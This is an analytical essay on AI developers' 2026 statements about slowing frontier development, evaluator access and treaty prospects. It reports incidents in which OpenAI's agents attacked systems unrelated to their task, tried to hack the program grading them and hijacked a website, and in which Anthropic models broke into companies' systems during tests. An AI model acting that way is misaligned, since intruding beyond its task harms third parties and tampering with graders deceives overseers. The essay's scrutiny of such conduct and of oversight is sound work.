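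Six days later Altman and two other founders of OpenAI, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a short note that went further. They expected that the world would eventually need an international authority to inspect superintelligence projects above some threshold. They also suggested that the leading projects might agree to limit how much capabilities grew each year. Such a limit would amount to pacing, and the authority would almost certainly require a treaty. But they did not ask any government to start negotiating one.

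Dario Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that nobody could have used the extra time well because the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei still doubted that anyone could stop AI or slow it by much. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was too simple to suppress, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. At most, he thought, democracies could slow down modestly by denying China chips to lengthen their lead, then using part of that lead to build more carefully.

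The same month, Amodei and Demis Hassabis shared a stage at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Hassabis said that a somewhat slower pace would give society time to adjust, but that it would take coordination. In an interview there, he said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. That condition would be very hard to meet without something like a treaty. Amodei would also have preferred more time, but he saw no way to enforce an agreement with America's adversaries. He said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, he and Hassabis would be the ones to settle the pace, and he was confident they could. His approach depended on China being too far behind for its consent to matter.

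### Two Anthropic texts in June

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark published on 4 June 2026, describes when the company would join other developers in a pause. Most of it is evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems. In one standard test, a model has to make a small training program run as fast as possible. A Claude model made it run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and a newer one made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

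Claude did less well at deciding what to try next. Favaro and Clark had a second copy of Claude compare the model's suggestions with what researchers did. The second copy judged the model's suggestion better in 64% of 129 cases where the researcher had gone off course, but in only about 20% of 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well. Favaro and Clark concluded that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived but could come sooner than most institutions were ready for.

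They think slowing AI development would probably be good if it could be done effectively. They want the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing, and the company's research institute would help develop ways to verify that developers had done so. If such verification existed, they write, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

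Before that condition is met, somebody has to invent the verification, and several well-funded developers in more than one country have to stop on the same terms. Favaro and Clark added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A treaty's drafters have to answer much the same questions, but Favaro and Clark did not ask governments to draft one. A single rival's refusal would also let Anthropic keep working, because the company expects to pause only if every developer near the frontier agrees. Favaro and Clark thought a pause by one company alone would achieve much less, since it would mainly change who was in front.

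Six days later Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a long programme for governments that does not include a slowdown. He asked for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

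According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework Anthropic published with Amodei's essay would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days. Bernie Sanders's later bill uses the same threshold but would temporarily halt training above it, whereas Anthropic's framework would let training continue under supervision.

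Internationally, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries and gradually attract other countries. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, which rules out anything like MIRI's inspectors with a veto over training runs. He allowed that governments might need harsher measures if AI came to look more like nuclear material than aircraft, but he did not want to call for them before the evidence justified it. Within a week, the company had said that it would probably pause under certain conditions, and Amodei had asked for laws that would do little to bring those conditions about.

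### What OpenAI's agents did

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which became public in July, did little damage, and nobody was hurt. People in the field were more alarmed by the agents' behavior. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation on 26 August. According to Amodei, the agents attacked systems unrelated to their task without being asked to, some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and they tried to hack the program that graded their performance.

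That last detail suggests a fairly ordinary cause. Developers train models by rewarding high grades, and a model can get a high grade by doing the task or by tampering with the grader. The explanation isn't reassuring, because every frontier developer trains models this way.

Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* also cites a Reuters report that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents, and that OpenAI officials had kept quiet about it. Some of Anthropic's models broke into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The break-ins became known in July, and Anthropic disclosed another case in early September.

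Until then, anyone who wanted a slowdown had to argue mostly from forecasts. The incidents showed that developers could lose control of the systems they already had, and sceptics could no longer call that speculation. The incidents did not show that a superintelligence would escape human control.

### The employees' request

"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' statement, appeared on 28 July and makes one request of the United States government. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signatories want it to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". "Automated" refers to AI that builds AI, so a government could develop those tools and still be unable to slow a developer whose researchers did the work themselves.

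CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported the statement alongside OpenAI's security incident and described it as a call for the government to slow AI down so that safety could catch up. The blogger Zvi pointed out that the signatories had asked for less.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the public list, saved on the first day, with 1,134 named or anonymous entries. The shares below are based on the most common employers given in that copy.

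| Employer | Signatories | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| All others | 18 | 2% |

The table shows each company's share of the signatories, not the share of its staff who signed. Google and Meta employ far more people than Anthropic, so the contrast in enthusiasm is larger than it appears in the table. xAI and the smaller laboratories together account for at most 18 signatories. Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check who they are.

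Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories by 2 August. The total reached 1,386 in early October, so only 62 people joined in the two months that included Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. Most people willing to sign had probably done so in the first week.

Prominent researchers are listed near the top, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, and Sutskever, who now works at Safe Superintelligence. The day after the statement came out, Altman told reporters at the Capitol that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, Axios reports, so it should not be read as a revolt by staff against management. He also said he had discussed with White House officials "the need to pace it as the models get more capable". OpenAI's involvement makes the statement weaker evidence of what employees independently think, but stronger evidence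 of the company's own position.

### Amodei's three steps

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in the second week of September. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". People outside the companies had made this complaint for years, and what the executives themselves signed in 2023 supported part of it. It got far more attention when it came from someone who had just given up a job at the company with the strongest reputation for caution. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits the resignation with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream.

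Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days later, on Saturday 12 September. He gives two reasons for changing his mind and does not include Coxon among them. The first, he writes, is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build the next generation. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

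He wants developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, but not to stop training. He wants them to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have. He thinks the extra time is more useful now than in 2023 because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. Gaining even a year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for safety research.

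The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order, and each asks something of different people.

The first is a commitment by Anthropic to give outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic can do this without any other party's agreement, although Amodei asks governments to require it of the other companies. The access does not itself slow development, but evaluators who already had it could tell whether a developer was keeping a later promise to slow down.

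In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Amodei says some kinds of coordination would need government support, and he asks for relief from antitrust law. Because legislation is slow, he wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

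In the third step, the one that bears on a treaty, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of rising ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on the SALT agreements of the 1970s.

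The newspaper's commentator thinks the comparison fails because satellites could count missiles, but nobody can measure an AI's rate of self-improvement from outside. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks just like one where it is answering users' questions. This is a good objection to monitoring from a distance. It is much weaker if evaluators like those in Amodei's first step also work inside Chinese companies, as Choussat and Khoja propose, but China would have to let them in.

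Amodei also wants to keep China behind. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists his requests: no sales of advanced chips to China, a crackdown on smuggling, and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. He wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". He is asking the United States to slow down while staying as far ahead as it can, and inviting China to cooperate with a plan partly designed to hold it back.

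The same commentary tests this combination against a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, whether two rivals race depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control and how sure they are that there is anything to win. Under some conditions both pause or both race. Under others, both would like to pause but fear betrayal, as in an assurance game, or the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. The commentator puts Amodei's essay in this last case because Amodei assumes that China would not stop. The laggard in the model stops racing if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if it has fewer chips. If the model is right, showing Beijing the evidence on incidents would help an agreement more than export controls would. The commentator counts one sentence in Amodei's essay on sharing such data and three paragraphs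 on chips. Chip controls could still help in the way Gan describes, by giving the leader more time to discover cheating.

### Replies from other developers

Altman replied to Amodei the same weekend, saying he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reports that he also promised to admit independent evaluators on the same terms. He therefore supported pacing but committed only to the first of Amodei's steps. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) adds that he expected the shift towards safety to involve some sacrifice, but thought it worthwhile to keep people confident that American companies were acting responsibly.

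Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this does not endorse any particular policy. It also does not commit xAI to anything, and Musk had signed the pause letter in March 2023 but still launched xAI that July. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto. This was in line with what he had said at Davos, but it added no commitment from Google DeepMind. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the same month that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, one of the two developments that had alarmed Amodei, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

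Meta said the least of the large American developers. Some of its employees had signed in July, but Mark Zuckerberg was not among the chief executives who supported the essay that weekend. He joined the White House accord on 29 September, alongside Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. He called the accord a starting point for standards across the industry.

Under the one-page accord, each company should have internal controls on what its models can do, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of this, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The controls should also keep AI systems from unintentionally breaking into other people's computers. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also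 describes a voluntary agreement on controls, audits and oversight. A company could comply fully without slowing the development of its models. Still, the accord committed Meta and Nvidia to safety measures, and Trump called it "morally binding" two weeks after he had rejected pacing.

DeepSeek and the other Chinese developers do not appear to have publicly discussed pacing, though China's state media have said a good deal about it. China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at Trivium, thinks that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. A Chinese company would find it awkward to endorse an American plan that the official press had attacked, so the developers'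 silence is weak evidence of what Chinese researchers believe.

Anthropic's offer to pause depends on every developer near the frontier, including some Chinese ones. Schaefer notes that about 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face (models that other people have adapted from a released model) are based on Chinese originals. Even if DeepSeek promised to slow down, anyone who had already downloaded its models could keep improving them.

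### Speed limits and a cap

By October the companies had moved on to discussing how a slowdown would work. Altman told OpenAI's employees about three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that he would struggle to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

On 30 November, Amodei published his own version, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which addresses American legislators and sets out five principles for a federal law. Developers would have to assess a new model's risks when they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it, and evaluators would work inside every frontier company. The other two principles concern speed. The government could block the training or release of models whose capabilities had outrun their safeguards, and the law would limit recursive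 self-improvement.

That limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a developer finishes a significantly more capable model. During that time, nobody could use the new model to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period.

In an invented example, a company needs 120 days to build its next model, and each new model doubles the speed of its research. Without a waiting period, the company finishes its first four models on days 120, 180, 210 and 225, and its sixth on day 236. If it has to wait 90 days before using each new model, it must keep working with older ones in the meantime. It then finishes the fourth model on day 330 and the sixth on day 382, almost five months later than without the wait. Research still accelerates, but people get weeks rather than days to study each model before the next one appears.

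The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect with a much more detailed model. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) reports that if such a law began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

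Amodei also announced steps Anthropic would take without waiting for Congress. It has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period, with an exception for safety work, and has postponed the main training of its next model from November to at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the delay is meant to address safety and security concerns. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that he would extend it if the work was not finished.

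His view of a pause, however, has hardly changed. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great and that safe AI is possible. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". This is the only promise to stop in these statements that does not depend on competitors. It depends on what the company believes, so nobody outside could tell when Anthropic was obliged to act on it.

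Amodei's view of a pause is also hard to reconcile with the 4 June text. Favaro and Clark could agree with him that a pause is infeasible for now, since there is no way yet to verify one. But they wanted the world to have the option, while Amodei, at least in November, did not think a pause would be desirable. In September he had ranked a full pause as the highest level of agreement with China. He may regard that level as a last resort, which would make the three texts consistent, but a government taking his views into account in negotiations would want to know whether he does.

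Whether slowing down requires a treaty depends on how much extra time making AI safe would take. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and in November he mentioned international coordination only sparingly. Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary, far longer than the American lead over China, so only an international agreement could provide it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, remarks that Amodei has to believe careful work will be enough, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of staying in the race to raise its standards.

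Amodei's numbers give some support to Lifland's conclusion. In September he hoped for an extra year or two. In November, according to Freedom Bunker, he said American developers rarely led Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. To get the extra time without falling behind, the United States would therefore need either chip controls that hold China back for longer or an agreement that China keeps. Amodei has asked Washington for both, but with much more confidence in the first.

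OpenAI replied within hours. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. This would cap AI's abilities, whereas Amodei would limit how quickly they improve. The OpenAI proposal would allow the superintelligence that campaigners want to prohibit, though it sounds closer to their goal than Amodei's does. Enforcing the limit would also require people to measure abilities greater than their own. A similar difficulty led MIRI's researchers to cap computing instead.

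Others in the industry object to the whole idea. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI with human interests but nothing about aligning the officials who would control the off switch. Le Pogam also expects that rules only the richest laboratories can afford to follow will protect those laboratories from competition. The first objection applies more strongly to a treaty, which would put the same power in fewer hands. The second is weaker against Anthropic's June thresholds, which exempt small companies, though it may apply to a company just as it grows large enough to compete.

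### Views, offers, requests and commitments

No developer has asked governments to negotiate the kind of treaty that MIRI or ControlAI wants. Developers have made firm commitments only about what they can do alone, such as admitting evaluators or delaying their own training. A company could also promise, without qualification, to join a pause that every major rival credibly joined, as the Stop the AI Race protesters asked. Anthropic came closest on 4 June, when it said it expected that it would join such a pause, but it did not promise to.

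The table lists the statements in order, including the appeal to the UN Security Council that Amodei and Altman made with Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

| Date | Statement | Kind | Support for a binding treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman asks Congress to license powerful models | Request to governments | No, though he favours international standards |
| May 2023 | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever expect a need for international inspections | View | Implied, but only eventually |
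| January 2026 | Amodei sees room for a modest slowdown behind chip controls | View | No |
| January 2026 | Hassabis would support a pause if everyone joined | Conditional preference | Not explicit |
| 4 June 2026 | Anthropic expects to pause if rivals verifiably do | Conditional preference | Not explicit, though the conditions resemble a treaty's terms |
| 10 June 2026 | Amodei asks for mandatory testing and a coalition of democracies | Request to governments | No |
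| 28 July 2026 | Employees ask for the tools to pace automated AI development | Request to governments | No, only preparation |
| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators | Commitment | No |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei wants limits agreed among democracies | Request to companies and governments | No |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei wants coordination with China, at up to four levels | Request to governments | Possible at the higher levels |
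| September 2026 | Altman agrees with pacing and will admit evaluators | View, with a commitment on evaluators | No |
| September 2026 | Musk and Hassabis support Amodei | View | No |
| 23 September 2026 | Amodei, Altman and Delangue ask for cooperation and common tests | Request to governments | No |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary commitment | No |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei asks for a legal waiting period | Request to governments | No |
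| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait and delays training | Commitment | No |
| 30 November 2026 | Altman and Brockman propose limits on superintelligence | View | Unclear |

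## How can outsiders tell whether a company's actions match its words?

Developers could make most of their 2026 statements about slowing down without giving anything up. ControlAI complained about this as early as June, when news outlets around the world reported that Anthropic wanted a global pause. Fortune (2026) wrote that the company had advocated one, on certain conditions. ControlAI correctly replied that Anthropic had not called for a pause. Favaro and Clark had written only that the world should have the option to pause, and that Anthropic expected to join a pause if its rivals verifiably did.

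### ControlAI's charge and the replies

ControlAI also accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being vague on purpose. It said their wording lets worried listeners, enthusiasts and investors each hear something they like without obliging either company to change course. Its main evidence was a CNN interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Jack Clark whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow down, and Clark answered, "We're going to keep building it." ControlAI added that Dario Amodei had called pausing an extreme position two years earlier, and that OpenAI had asked Congress for regulation in 2023 and warned against it in 2025. In a June 2026 essay, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki wrote that an international organisation should make it possible to slow development "when needed". They also named an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's goals.

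ControlAI compared all this to how oil and tobacco companies once talked about the harm their products did. It advised discounting vague language and trusting actions and unequivocal statements. By that rule, the AI companies' clearest message was that they intended to build AI that builds AI.

Several readers objected in the comments. One showed that ControlAI had cut Clark's answer short, leaving out his remarks that the car he was driving had a gas pedal but no brake pedal and that people might one day want to ease off. ControlAI had also said that Clark avoided the subject of losing control, but he ended that answer by asking how people could keep control of fleets of AI scientists. And it had left out Anthropic's promise to organise discussions about coordination and publish the results, though the same reader admitted that this was much weaker than a promise to pause. These corrections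 are fair, and they make the interview consistent with the essay Clark had co-written, though he doesn't call for a pause in either.

Another reader defended the distinction between wanting a brake and wanting to use it now. Someone who expects AI to go well if developers take sensible precautions can want a brake as one of those precautions and still think that stopping today would waste enormous benefits. That position sounds like hedging to someone who expects extinction. The two disagree about the facts, and a company that states its side tactfully is not necessarily manipulating anyone.

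ControlAI showed that the headlines were wrong, but not that the companies meant to mislead. An honest company that was unsure what to do would also write vaguely. ControlAI also has an interest in the answer, since its case for a ban is stronger if companies cannot be trusted to slow down by themselves. It made one prediction that others could check, that the companies' actions would change little.

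### Why racing proves little

Outsiders can't always rely on a company's actions, because the most visible one, continuing development, is almost no evidence of whether it is sincere. In a prisoner's dilemma, whoever slows down alone does worst, so a company that sincerely wants a joint slowdown will ask for one and keep racing until it gets one, just as an insincere company will.

This defence has limits. It only excuses a company from steps that would help a rival overtake it. A developer can state exactly when it would pause, let critics inspect its work, pay for research on verification or endorse the text of a treaty without falling far behind. If it declines to do these things, it cannot blame the race. Some kinds of conduct would be plainly inconsistent with asking for a joint slowdown:

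- carrying on after rivals have met the company's stated conditions, or adding new conditions once they have
- opposing in private, or before lawmakers, an agreement that the company requests in public
- promising investors a pace of development that the requested agreement would forbid
- keeping out the inspectors who would have to verify a joint slowdown
- making a later agreement harder to enforce, for example by publishing the weights of a frontier model.

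### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that an insincere actor would avoid because of its price. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere about slowing down or to want only the good publicity. Almost any company might publish an essay in favour of slowing down, say 90% of the sincere ones and 80% of the insincere ones. After reading the essay, the observer should put the chance that the company is sincere at

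0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%,

which is hardly more than before. Now suppose the company gives a critic a desk, a laptop and the right to publish. That is a nuisance for a company that keeps its promises and a serious danger for one that doesn't, so perhaps 60% of sincere companies would do it and only 10% of insincere ones. The same calculation gives 86%. If the company refuses, the figure falls to 31%. These percentages are invented. What matters is the difference between the two kinds of company, so a sacrifice can be expensive and still reveal little.

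Amodei used this kind of argument in the autumn, when Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed nine things that seemed at odds with Anthropic's call to slow down. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied with a list of choices that had cost the company money, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic had made its filters against biological weapons so strict that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise laxer ones. It had built its first models of the powerful Mythos class by February but held back general release until June so that selected partners could fix their security first. It had also refused to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. Amodei described the first four items on Calvin's list as ordinary business that predated his September essay, and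 agreed that Anthropic could have handled some of the others better.

Holding back the Mythos models is the most convincing item on the list, because a company that cared only about winning would have kept the lead that Anthropic partly gave up. Amodei's support for export controls on chips is less convincing, since the controls also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The list is good evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety, but poor evidence of whether it supports a treaty, because only the export controls have much to do with international agreement. Amodei says the controls let democracies negotiate from strength, but Beijing sees them as hostile.

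### Five questions about a promise

The table turns these points into questions that an outsider can ask about any promise.

| Question | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is it specific and dated? | A named step by a named day | Support for "pacing" |
| Would it cost an insincere company more than a sincere one? | Admitting critics who can publish | An essay or a signature |
| Does it hold if rivals carry on? | Yes, or only under exact published conditions | Only if "everyone" joins |
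| Do investors and lawmakers hear the same thing? | The same commitment appears in legal filings and testimony | The company reassures one audience and alarms another |
| Can outsiders check it? | Independent people see the evidence and publish | The company reports on itself |

A company that promises to pause can reasonably answer no to the third question, since pausing alone may achieve little. The conditions for pausing then have to be exact enough for a rival to know when it has met them. Amodei's September essay was not exact about speed. Cheng (2026) quotes its call to slow the pace of improvement in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, along with the remark that "progress will still seem fast", which could describe almost any rate of progress.

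### Did the evaluators get in?

The promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access is much easier to test. Amodei made it on 12 September, and Altman quickly matched it. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators were to have offices, badges and company laptops, but neither man gave a date.

Anthropic made a poor start by naming Accenture as its first evaluator, since the consulting firm already ran a joint business group with Anthropic and Anthropic would pay it for the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a developer should do this job. In October, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

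The terms improved on 15 October, 33 days after the promise, when Anthropic announced that six employees of the nonprofit METR had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

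OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. The table shows who is examining what at each company. The details about OpenAI come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Company | Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Employee-like access; no approval needed to publish |
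| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report | Limited access; approval needed to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; nothing public about internal-only models |
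| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These evaluators are respected, and no law required OpenAI to invite them. But they have no access to the company's Slack messages and can speak only to certain people. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise, which it has so far kept only in part. It could still keep that promise in full, since it and Transluce plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

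OpenAI's treatment of its staff makes this harder to judge. In October it fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. Balesni also says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators who rely on conversations with staff will learn less, whoever is right about the firings.

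Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord, which calls only for an outside auditor or evaluator. They never promised employee-level access, so they have not broken that promise, but they earn less credit than the two companies that made it.

A treaty would need more than even Anthropic has offered. METR is not allowed to see the architecture of Anthropic's models, but inspectors would have to examine it under a treaty that restricted research on training methods, as MIRI's draft does. Anthropic also chose METR and could legally end the arrangement. Still, the company has shown that critics can work inside a frontier developer, which makes it harder to dismiss inspections as unthinkable.

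### Did development slow down?

There is no sign that it did in the two months after Amodei's essay. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 around the end of September. By October, Google and Meta had released their new models, Argon and Wonder, which could add to competitive pressure, as Mowshowitz notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later in the autumn.

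The best measurement comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October, in a project separate from the embedded evaluators. It concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times as high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, again with much uncertainty. If that is right, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without using AI in its research.

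METR gave little weight to the most dramatic figure, from informal polls in which employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The employees put little effort into their answers, and one person working faster does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress.

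These findings show that Anthropic's words had made no measurable difference by the end of October, but they don't prove that it ignored its own appeal. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models behind the acceleration, which Anthropic finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Most of the period that METR measured therefore came before the essay, and Amodei had never said that Anthropic would slow its research alone. Anthropic took its first clear step to slow its own work on 30 November, when it announced the training delay and the 14-day wait. That wait is less than a quarter as long as the one it wants Congress to require of everyone, which is roughly what one would expect from a company willing to slow down somewhat on its own, but not as much as it wants all companies to.

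Anthropic had already reported an acceleration of about 1.7 times in a technical document on its Haiku 5.5 model, as Infobae notes. But outsiders have an independent estimate, which also covers unreleased models, only because Anthropic let METR make one. OpenAI and Google have not published a comparable outside measurement, but this does not mean they are moving more slowly. If observers punish the company that discloses the most, other companies will learn to share less.

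Anthropic did not disclose everything either, and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, explained that the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster (his full reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This is a reasonable defence, since a publication that sped up every rival would defeat its own purpose. But withholding the evidence leaves the public relying on the judgement of METR, which takes no payment from companies but depends on them for access and free use of their models.

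Both leading companies also say openly that they are working towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI reports strong progress towards an AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028. A company can race towards this goal and still consistently ask for a speed limit, but doing so would contradict a request for a ban, which neither company has made.

### Promises to pause in the companies' own rules

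Frontier developers publish frameworks that set out which safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to slow or stop if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate, but made some allowance for rivals. The first let Anthropic loosen its rules in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless competitor. Under a footnote in the second, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. Version 3.0, adopted in early 2026, dropped the commitment to slow or stop.

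Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. The company promises a risk report every three to six months, a safety plan that it can revise, and points at which senior figures can veto large advances. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change the contents at any time. He adds that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility.

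The logic of collective action partly supports Amodei. If pausing alone would mainly hand the lead to a less careful developer, promising to do so was a mistake, and it was better for Anthropic to say so in advance than to break the promise when the time came. But the company knew it had competitors when it made the promise, and gave it up as its models approached the point where it might have mattered. That is good reason to consider this history when judging Anthropic's newer statement that it "would stop" if it came to believe safe AI was impossible.

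A threshold constrains a company only if someone outside the company can judge when it has been reached. The new version of Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, but Cotra's assessment came first.

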